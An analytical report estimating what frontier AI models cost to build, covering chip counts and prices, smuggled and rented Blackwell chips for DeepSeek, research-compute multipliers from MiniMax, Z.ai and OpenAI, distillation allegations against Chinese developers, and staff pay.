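The number of chips is smaller if the 100 megawatts also has to cover cooling and electrical losses. Data centres typically draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as their computing equipment uses, which would leave enough power for 40,000 to 63,000 chips. The type of chip matters even more. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts with the same overhead. At that rate, 100 megawatts would run only 48,000 GB200s, but they would have the computing power of 121,000 H100s.

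When a developer's spending is also known, it can be used to check the estimate from power. OpenAI disclosed about 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion is 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

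The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. The main power figure, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. That figure would give Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, or OpenAI may have misjudged its rival's capacity.

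### SemiAnalysis's count for DeepSeek

In January 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. If the total is right, the other 30,000 would be H20s, though the article does not say how many had arrived. High-Flyer, which shares chips with DeepSeek, had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021. Patel and colleagues put total capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the clusters at $944 million.

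These figures rest on SemiAnalysis's Accelerator Model, a paid product, and the free part of the article cites no invoices, shipping records or named witnesses. Chip prices still allow a check on the $1.6 billion figure. In four smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected, the manufacturer's price was about $25,000 per H100 in three and $37,500 in the fourth. At those prices, 20,000 H100s and H800s cost $500 million to $750 million. Adding 30,000 H20s at $12,000 each brings the total to between $0.9 billion and $1.1 billion, or up to $1.4 billion with networking. The A100s could account for much of the difference, so $1.6 billion looks somewhat high but not unreasonable.

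The $944 million is harder to interpret because the article does not say what period it covers. If 50,000 chips each drew as much power as an H100, they would need about 73 megawatts. At Epoch AI's operating cost of $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt, running them would cost about $65 million a year. SemiAnalysis must therefore have counted many years of operation or included other costs, such as rent for data-centre space. If both of its figures cover four years of continuous use, each of DeepSeek's chips cost about $1.45 an hour.

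DeepSeek has not published its own fleet count, and its papers give chip numbers only for particular runs. Nvidia told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s, which contradicts SemiAnalysis's inclusion of H100s in its list. American rules never allowed the H100 to be sold freely to China, but the H800 was legal until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. IFP, a think tank that favours export controls, holds that DeepSeek trained its models on American chips that suppliers sold legally because the restrictions came late. Patel and colleagues also give the lag in controls as the main reason DeepSeek could build such a large cluster. If DeepSeek had no H100s, the hardware bill would fall by between $250 million and $375 million, and the remaining 40,000 chips would still be about twenty times as many as V3's run needed.

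### The price of an hour

A developer that rents GPUs pays the market rate for each GPU-hour. The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI, and large customers with long contracts paid less. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 an hour in 2024. The range of $1.50 to $3 that the previous section used for H800s covers these figures.

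For a developer that owns its chips, analysts still use the method that Ben Cottier and colleagues set out in 2024 in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They take a chip's share of a server's price and add 23% for the equipment that connects servers. The 23% comes from a reference design in which this equipment makes up 19% of the finished cluster's cost, or about 23% of the cost of everything else (19 ÷ 81). Another expert gave Cottier and colleagues a range of 10% to 20% for clusters of A100s, so the true addition could be lower.

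The next step is to estimate how quickly the hardware loses value. Newer chips offer more computing per dollar each year, and Cottier and colleagues assume that existing ones lose value at the same rate. A chip is worth 72% of its purchase price after one year. For short periods, this is close to a steady annual loss of 32% of its value at the start of the run:

hardware cost per hour ≈ server price per chip × 1.23 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760

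If an H100's share of the server costs $30,000, a round number within the range of the smuggling cases, the total with networking is $36,900. With 8,760 hours in a year, the formula gives $1.36 an hour for a run that starts when the chip is new and $0.98 for one that starts a year later. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $0.15 an hour if cooling and losses increase consumption by 30%. The new chip therefore costs about $1.51 an hour to own, while renting one in 2024 cost over $2.

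Accountants more often spread the purchase price evenly over a fixed service life. The table applies this method to the same H100 and multiplies the hourly cost by V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, assuming the H800 cost the same as the H100.

| Service life | Cost per hour, chip always in use | Cost per hour, chip in use 80% of the time | V3's run at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.56 | $1.91 | $5.3 million |
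| 4 years | $1.20 | $1.47 | $4.1 million |
| 5 years | $0.99 | $1.20 | $3.4 million |
| 6 years | $0.85 | $1.03 | $2.9 million |

Doubling the chips' assumed life from three years to six cuts the estimated cost of the training run by almost half, although DeepSeek would have paid the same for the chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* uses a rate of a little over a dollar an hour, which is about the hourly cost of owning a chip for six years. DeepSeek's assumption of $2 an hour is closer to the hourly cost over three years, or to a market rent.

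The table also shows the effect of idle time, which Cottier and colleagues' formula ignores. The formula counts only the hours a model used, so if chips stand idle a fifth of the time, the cost of those idle hours isn't assigned to any model. It also leaves out interest, maintenance staff and the data-centre building. A company that rents out chips has to recover all of these costs from its customers and make a profit, which helps explain why Cottier and colleagues found rental prices about twice as high on average. For a developer that owns its chips, amortised hardware plus electricity is a reasonable lower bound, and market rent is usually a reasonable upper bound. Cheap power makes little difference to either bound, since even free electricity would cut the four-year cost by only about a tenth.

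Neither method shows how much money a developer needs before it can start training. At $36,900 each, 2,048 chips cost about $76 million, nearly 14 times DeepSeek's figure for the V3 run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's training hardware cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run used up only $40 million of hardware value and energy.

### Smuggled chips

For smuggled chips, both the number and the price are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates. For the first, Epoch AI starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents covered by indictments and press investigations. It reduces this total to allow for false allegations and failed shipments, then raises it for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and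 80% of cases are discovered. This gives a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by their likely sales, which gives 700,000. The two ranges overlap, but each spans about a factor of ten, so the overlap does not strongly confirm either estimate.

In *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, Mahadik attributes to Epoch AI a figure of about two million smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. That is well above the top of the April range, and Mahadik does not explain the difference.

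The largest single case is an American indictment of three people with ties to Super Micro Computer, a server maker. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. The charges are allegations, and the indictment does not name the company. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of the servers in China.

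A smuggled chip costs more than a legal one. In one of Epoch AI's cases, about 2,000 chips with a manufacturer's price of $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, a buyer paid $120 million for 2,400 chips, or $50,000 each. Epoch AI thinks resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. If the H100 in the earlier example cost $50,000 and the networking equipment cost the normal price, the chip would cost about $2.18 an hour over four years at 80% use, compared with $1.47 for the legal chip. The smuggled chip would probably also be harder to get repaired, and if it lasted three years it would cost $2.86 an hour. An analyst who applies American rental prices to a smuggled fleet may therefore set the upper bound too low.

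### Capacity rented abroad

A Chinese developer can also use banned chips without bringing them into China. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. Renting Blackwell chips abroad does not appear to be illegal for Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

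Most methods for counting chips fail in such cases. The chips never enter China's import statistics, satellite images show them in another country, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimate. They also don't appear in the developer's capital expenditure, because a cloud company owns them. Mahadik cites a report of 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $70,000 per chip, but if ByteDance rents it, only the rent belongs in ByteDance's costs, and adding the purchase price would count the same chips twice.

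This isn't unique to China. Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but the press has reported on those two developers' cloud bills. Without a bill, an outsider needs to know which data centre the developer used, how many chips it reserved and for how long to estimate the cost.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* alleged that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes the alleged route, based on six unnamed sources. Suppliers reportedly installed and tested the servers legally in Southeast Asia, and dealers then took them apart, moved them through customs under false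 pretences and reassembled them in China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" but follows up reports of smuggling. It also called the account far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

A senior American official made a similar allegation in February 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official said DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The Telegraph India, under the same title, reported that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

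The first public technical evidence came in November 2026 from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs. Before training, software fills a model with seemingly random numbers. A GPU divides this work among its processing units, so how many units it has affects where each number ends up. Hopper chips have 132 units, B200s and B300s have 148, and GB200s and GB300s have 152. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few intact, such as those for symbols that never occur in the training text.

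DePue worked out the settings DeepSeek had used and tried to recreate the surviving numbers on real chips. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that an H100 reproduced V3's numbers, while a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows DePue selected from V4-Flash. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows. V4-Pro's pattern fits a GB200 or GB300. DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. A specially configured AMD chip could produce the same layout, but DePue ruled that out for V4-Flash and thought it very unlikely for V4-Pro.

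This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells when it started building V4, but weaker evidence about the rest of the training, which could have moved to other chips. DePue's report, quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, says the result "supports, without proving" the use of Blackwells for training. The result does not establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The method also cannot settle the older dispute over DeepSeek's H100s, because H100s and H800s leave the same pattern.

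The Information's sources for the smuggling allegation described eight-chip servers, which are easier to move. B200s and B300s come in such servers, but the most common systems for GB200s and GB300s hold 72 chips and would be harder to smuggle. V4-Pro's pattern therefore fits rented capacity abroad a little better than it fits the alleged smuggling.

The new evidence also changes the estimated cost of V4-Pro's pre-training, which was $12 million to $54 million in the previous section, assuming H800-class chips. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast, so the run would need 3.1 million GPU-hours at 35% utilisation or 7.2 million at 15%. The table assumes a four-year life, 80% use and the same electricity price as before.

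| How DeepSeek got the chips | Cost per hour | V4-Pro's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Bought at $70,000 each, including installation | $2.71 | $8 million to $19 million |
| Bought at twice that price from smugglers | $5.21 | $16 million to $37 million |
| Rented at twice the cost of ownership | $5.43 | $17 million to $39 million |

Blackwells cost more per hour than H800s but finish so much sooner that the run may have been cheaper on them, even at smuggled-chip prices. DePue's much larger figure of $200 million to $300 million is the cost of buying the hardware for some of the Chinese clusters. If a run occupied such a cluster for two to three months of a four-year life, its share of that cost would be $8 million to $19 million, the same as in the first row. This agreement only modestly supports the first-row estimate, because both calculations use $70,000 per chip and DePue is not confident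 in the number of chips.

### Huawei's chips and the plan for V5

DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main training hardware for V5 in 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces this report to a Chinese newspaper that cited several industry sources. Neither company has confirmed the plan, but DeepSeek said in September 2026 that the two had tuned software for a system of 128 Ascend 950s (Expansión, *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia*, 2026).

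Until now DeepSeek has used Ascend chips mainly for inference. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) reported in June 2026 that Huawei and research institutes in Shenzhen had completed post-training of V4-Pro, a model DeepSeek had already released, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The team showed that such training is possible, but not that DeepSeek had done it or what it would cost.

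Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, a study of the 4,000 most-downloaded open models, found that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) was the only notable laboratory to disclose training on Ascend chips. Yet DePue's method matched Z.ai's models to Hopper chips. A company may train one model on domestic chips and its others on Nvidia's, so one disclosure is not enough to price all of its chips.

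The cost of training on Ascend chips depends on both their price and how well they run. Epoch AI's figures imply about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Horinger, compared with about 945 for the mix of Nvidia chips that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If a megawatt of data centre costs the same in both cases, each unit of rated speed costs about twice as much with Huawei's chips. Rated speed may also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform, as Epoch AI cautions, and The Decoder mentions earlier reports that DeepSeek had struggled with their performance. If V3's software reached 33% utilisation on Nvidia chips but only 20% on Ascends, a run of the same size would need 65% more chip time, on top of the higher price. The 20% is an assumption, because DeepSeek has published no utilisation figure for training on Ascend.

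MegaObzor's *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, a secondary report, puts DeepSeek's order for one version of the chip at 160,000 units, all for inference at a single data centre. Each can perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If its 16-bit speed is half that, a pre-training run the size of V4-Pro's would take about 27 million chip-hours at 20% utilisation. A sixteenth of the reported order, 10,000 chips, could finish it in less than four months. The price DeepSeek pays for the chips is not public, but if they last four years and are in use 80% of the time, every $10,000 of installed cost per chip would add just under $10 million to the cost of the run.

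## What the final training run leaves out: experiments, data and distillation

A developer pays for far more chip-hours than its final training run uses. Much of the extra time goes on deciding what to train. Engineers test a change to the model's design or data on a small version of the model, then test it on a larger one if it helps. Each test is cheap, but a hundred tests that each use 1% of the final run's chip-hours cost as much as the final run. Developers also do larger trial runs to prepare for the final one, abandon runs that go wrong, and train some models that they never release. A single experiment can cost more than the model it leads to. DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about two and a half times as many GPU-hours as R1.

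Developers also use chips to generate synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the Olmo team used millions of GPU-hours for synthetic data, on a US government supercomputer and on cloud credits from a public research programme. Training the closely related Olmo 3.1 took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, so generating the data may have taken more chip time than training on it, though on different chips. The team did not have the chips or money to do this on its own, so most of that cost would be missing from its own bills.

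### The final run's share of research compute

Few developers publish their total research compute. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they listed in Hong Kong, and Denain and Wu compared those totals with the estimated cost of the models each company released. A company pays for most of a model's research some months before the release, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they matched spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025.

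Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the same ranges for utilisation and price used for DeepSeek in earlier sections. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing values at random from those ranges. Each time, they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, so an error in either would affect all the models in the same direction. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, but the range is 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The lower range would make the final runs more expensive and raise their share.

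| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| MiniMax, without its video models' final runs | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 12.2% | 8.2 |

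The multiplier is 1 divided by the share. It gives the total research compute for each dollar spent on a final run.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not publish enough to calculate its FLOP, so Denain and Wu estimated a cost of $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They attribute about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs to this model, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million in final-run spending implied by a 22.6% share. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the calculation removes the video models' final runs but leaves their experiments in the total.

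Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its $216 million covers fees to outside computing providers but not the servers that Z.ai owns. The omission probably matters little. Z.ai's depreciation on all its property and equipment was 270 million yuan (about $38 million) in 2024, and even if research servers accounted for all of that, the share would fall only to about 10.5%.

The OpenAI estimate rests on documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, so its figures for the final quarter are projections. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed $3 billion for training compute and another $1 billion for research compute, spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If the company had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs 8%. The cost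 of training GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying all the low values gives $130 million, and multiplying all the high values gives $1.2 billion.

All these shares are of spending. Shares of FLOP would be different, because chips used for experiments stand idle more often while engineers fix faults or wait for the next run. If Z.ai's experiments achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 22% of its FLOP but 12.3% of its spending.

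Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what already works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. They also point out that MiniMax is the company Anthropic accuses of copying most from its Claude models. This is weak support for their explanation, because MiniMax's high share depends on a video model and Claude does not generate video. For text models alone, MiniMax's share is close to those of the other two companies.

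### Applying the multipliers to DeepSeek-V3

Multiplying V3's $5.576 million by 4.4 gives $25 million, and by 10.4 gives $58 million. Z.ai's multiplier gives $45 million. These figures include the final run but not staff or purchased data.

The starting figure is at least compatible with the multipliers. Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 1,513 trillion FLOP per second for models trained in 8-bit arithmetic, as V3 mostly was. With 23% utilisation and a price of $2.12, the middle values of their ranges, their formula gives a cost of about $5.6 million for V3's pre-training, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported for the whole run.

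The range of $25 million to $58 million is only a rough guide, because it comes from three companies and the uncertainty about each is as large as the differences between them. MiniMax's range without video, for instance, would put V3 anywhere from $24 million to $87 million. The multipliers also come from annual totals for all of a company's models. Applying them to V3 assigns research costs in proportion to the cost of each final run, but some of the work behind V3 also served R1, and some probably served V4. It makes no sense to multiply R1's $294,000, because that figure leaves out the pre-training that Denain and Wu count as part of a final run.

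DeepSeek may also have needed more experiments than MiniMax or Z.ai, because it developed new methods, or fewer than OpenAI, because it could learn from OpenAI's results. DeepSeek's chip supply suggests that the range is too low. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would cost $29 million to rent for a year at $2 an hour, if DeepSeek used them 80% of the time. On the same assumptions, the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis estimates DeepSeek had would cost $140 million. Some of those chips may have served customers or High-Flyer, but if DeepSeek used even half of them for research, it spent more than $58 million a year.

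The shares also change over time. OpenAI's probably fell in 2025, when its research budget nearly doubled but GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributed the smaller run to market pressure and predicted that GPT-6 would need a larger one. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, about seven times its total for 2024, including the computing used to serve users. Because OpenAI has grown so much, a ratio from 2024 may be a poor guide to its current spending.

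Frequent releases make the final run harder to define. Z.ai released six versions of its GLM model in about 11 months. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as the same size and design as GLM-5.2, with one more month of work on post-training. An analyst can treat that month as a new final run or as an addition to the old one. Denain and Wu count a shared base model only once, but a company that releases every improvement will still show a higher share for final runs than one that keeps intermediate versions private.

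### Data that developers buy

Research compute does not include what a developer pays others for data. American developers hire companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay mathematicians, doctors and other experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) puts these companies' earnings in the billions of dollars. No comparable figure exists for DeepSeek, and a multiplier based only on compute would miss any such purchases.

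Z.ai's accounts give a small clue about its spending on data. Z.ai records outsourced work such as data annotation (adding labels or answers to data) under technical services and consultation, which is part of its cost of revenue, the cost of delivering its services to customers. This line made up 17.5% of the cost of revenue in 2022, 1.4% in 2023, 6.7% in 2024 and 6.5% in the first half of 2025. The 2024 amount was only 9.1 million yuan (about $1.3 million), and annotation was just one part of it.

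Those shares describe customer projects, and Z.ai's research budget was 16 times as large as its cost of revenue in 2024. If outside data services took the same 6.7% of the research budget, they would have cost about $20 million. The true figure is probably lower, because computing takes up a much larger share of the research budget than of spending on customer projects. It is not zero, because Z.ai also buys data cleaning and model evaluation for its research.

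Large technology companies can get some of their data without buying it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* cites Xiaomi's device data and ByteDance's video. The business that produced such data bears most of the cost of collecting it, and an outsider has no invoice from which to assign a share to the model. Independent developers have no such source, and according to the article, they would suffer most if they lost the cheaper alternative of learning from a competitor's model.

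### Distillation and the American allegations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Most developers distill their own models, for example to make a smaller version that is cheaper to run, and the cost is then part of their research compute. When a developer distills another company's model, it pays for access, and the other company's chips generate the outputs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the company was still training the resulting model. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic bases its attributions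 on network addresses and account data, which outsiders cannot check. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and uses the episode to argue for export controls.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.ai alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5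 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. DeepSeek acknowledges in its own report that the figure leaves out data. But most of the American models on the agencies' list came out too late to have contributed to the run that the $5.6 million covers. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later that year. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3 and R1. For the original V3, the plausible teachers on the list are GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

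There is a similar disagreement about Moonshot's Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. The agencies may have seen account records that Lambert has not.

None of the six companies appears to have answered the advisory publicly. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's technological self-reliance, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had cut the calculations needed for attention by an order of magnitude because they had fewer chips. Both his account and the allegations could be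 true, since more efficient attention reduces the computing a model needs to process long texts, while distillation supplies some of the text it learns from.

### What copied outputs cost and what they save

The cost of distillation depends on the number of tokens and the price per token. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would account for 130 to 325 billion of these. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's share would have cost $2 million to $5 million, or 1% to 4% of its research compute spending for a year. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost less than $60,000.

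The price per token may well have been lower. The agencies describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Subscriptions have a fixed monthly fee, so heavy users pay much less per token and the American company bears more of the computing cost. But the Chinese companies also had to pay the resellers that hid their location, replace blocked accounts and filter the answers. Anthropic could count only the exchanges with its own models that it detected. Even if DeepSeek used ten times as many tokens from all American models combined, the bill would be under $600,000.

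The savings from distillation are separate and probably much larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. DeepSeek greatly improved existing Alibaba models by training them on about 4 billion tokens of R1's answers. On one mathematics benchmark, the improvement matched what would be expected from a more than hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, but on a harder science benchmark it matched only a several-fold increase. The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 34% on the science questions, compared with R1's 72%.

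Suppose a developer spends $40 million on research compute and $2 million on copied outputs, and would have needed $120 million of research compute without those outputs. Its cost is $42 million and its saving is $78 million. Adding the two gives $120 million, which is the cost of a different project without access to the American models.

Only the $42 million belongs in the developer's cost, because that is all it spent, whether or not the copying was lawful or fair. The cost of making the teacher model good is already in the accounts of OpenAI or Anthropic, and charging it to the student's developer would count it twice. A maker of generic drugs also benefits from clinical trials that another company paid for, and nobody adds those trials to its costs. If analysts did charge developers for work that others paid for, they would also have to charge every developer for the published research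 it uses, including American developers that adopt DeepSeek's methods.

The agencies' phrase "true cost" could mean either what DeepSeek paid for the data or the value of what it obtained. The payment belongs in the total but is probably small. The value could be very large, but it isn't a cost to DeepSeek.

The saving does matter for predicting what would happen if American companies blocked access. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra and acknowledges that it distils too, expects Chinese progress to continue with little disruption. Developers use copied answers mainly to give a model a first grasp of a task. The larger gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. R1-Zero learned to reason without a starting set of worked answers, though less efficiently. Interconnects adds that generating the model's own attempts takes most of the computing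 in reinforcement learning, and that a developer cannot replace them with answers from someone else's model.

Beren's argument also explains why distillation is attractive to a developer with little money. Distillation replaces the human experts whom American developers pay, with much of the same quality at a much lower price. A developer that lost access to closed models could hire experts in China instead, which would raise its recorded cost even if its models got no better. Some would not need to, because open-weight models can also serve as teachers. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open models may be easier to learn from. A developer that uses an open model as a teacher runs it on its own chips, so the cost is part of its research compute.

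## Staff, parent companies and shared clusters

An estimate of research compute leaves out the pay of the people who plan the experiments and write the software. Outsiders seldom see a payroll, so they multiply the number of people who worked on a model by the share of their time they spent on it, their yearly pay and the length of the project. This is harder when a parent company or a university pays some of those people. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a developer shares chips with its parent.

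### Headcount and pay

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They counted the contributors named in each model's paper and assumed that each spent between 5% and 80% of full time on the project, with a median of 20%. Google's paper sorts contributors by role, so for Gemini they set a separate workload for each role. Using two websites that collect salary data, they estimated total pay at $210,000 to $690,000 a year per person, with a median of $330,000. Base salaries ranged only from $140,000 to $160,000, while shares were worth from $35,000 to $490,000.

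Author lists are a loose guide to effort. OhmyNews' *2차 투자 유치 막바지, 딥시크 매출이 뒤집은 계산* reports that 131 people, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, signed a September 2026 paper on the system in which DeepSeek's AI agents practise tasks. If each spent 20% of full time on it, the work took the equivalent of 26 full-time people and cost $8.6 million a year at the American median. At 5% it cost $2.2 million, and at 80% it cost $35 million. Adding up estimates for several papers makes the error worse, because the same people sign many of them. DeepSeek has only about 300 employees, according to 黄's *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (2026), so nearly half the company may have signed the September paper.

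A company-wide headcount avoids counting people twice. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 in January 2025, half the later figure. Job advertisements show where a company is growing, but not how many posts it fills. 黄 reports about 150 openings in one DeepSeek team, which builds software for agents. The Business Times reports that DeepSeek has also been hiring engineers to design an inference chip, and their pay doesn't belong in the cost of any current model. Chinese companies often state in their annual filings how many employees have social insurance. This is firmer evidence, but anyone on an affiliate's payroll appears in the affiliate's filing instead.

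Pay is harder to observe than headcount. Patel and colleagues mention alleged offers of more than $1.3 million a year for promising candidates, but this can't have been typical. The Standard's *DeepSeeks first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* gives DeepSeek's net loss for 2025 as 935 million yuan and implies revenue of just under 50 million, so DeepSeek booked costs of roughly 980 million yuan (about $140 million), ignoring any other income. Paying 150 people $1.3 million each would have cost $195 million, more than the total booked costs. Paying them $330,000 each would have cost $50 million, which fits within the booked costs and is still nine times DeepSeek's figure for the V3 run. This check fails if High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, paid some of the staff.

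### Shares and bonuses

Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff account for 29–49% of development cost, or 19–33% if equity is left out. If the same models are at the ends of both ranges, equity made up 43–49% of staff costs, which an estimate based only on cash pay would have missed.

Those percentages describe models released between 2020 and 2023 and are a poor guide to newer ones. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total computing for a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final training run, while the company data in the previous section imply 4.4 to 10.4 times. More computing lowers the staff share unless spending on staff grows just as fast. OpenAI's staff spending may nearly have kept pace, since research compute took about $5 billion of its $7.8 billion research and development budget in 2024, leaving up to 36% for staff, data and everything else. Estimating staff cost separately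 and adding it to the computing cost is safer than applying an old percentage.

Shares in a private company are hard to value because they have no market price. DeepSeek's shares had none until its first outside funding round in June 2026. In July, the luggage maker Anhui Korrun disclosed that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265%. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) uses that price to value the whole company at about 351 billion yuan. If DeepSeek gave its staff 1% of the company at that valuation, on condition that they stay for four years, the grant would cost about 880 million yuan a year, almost as much as everything DeepSeek booked in 2025.

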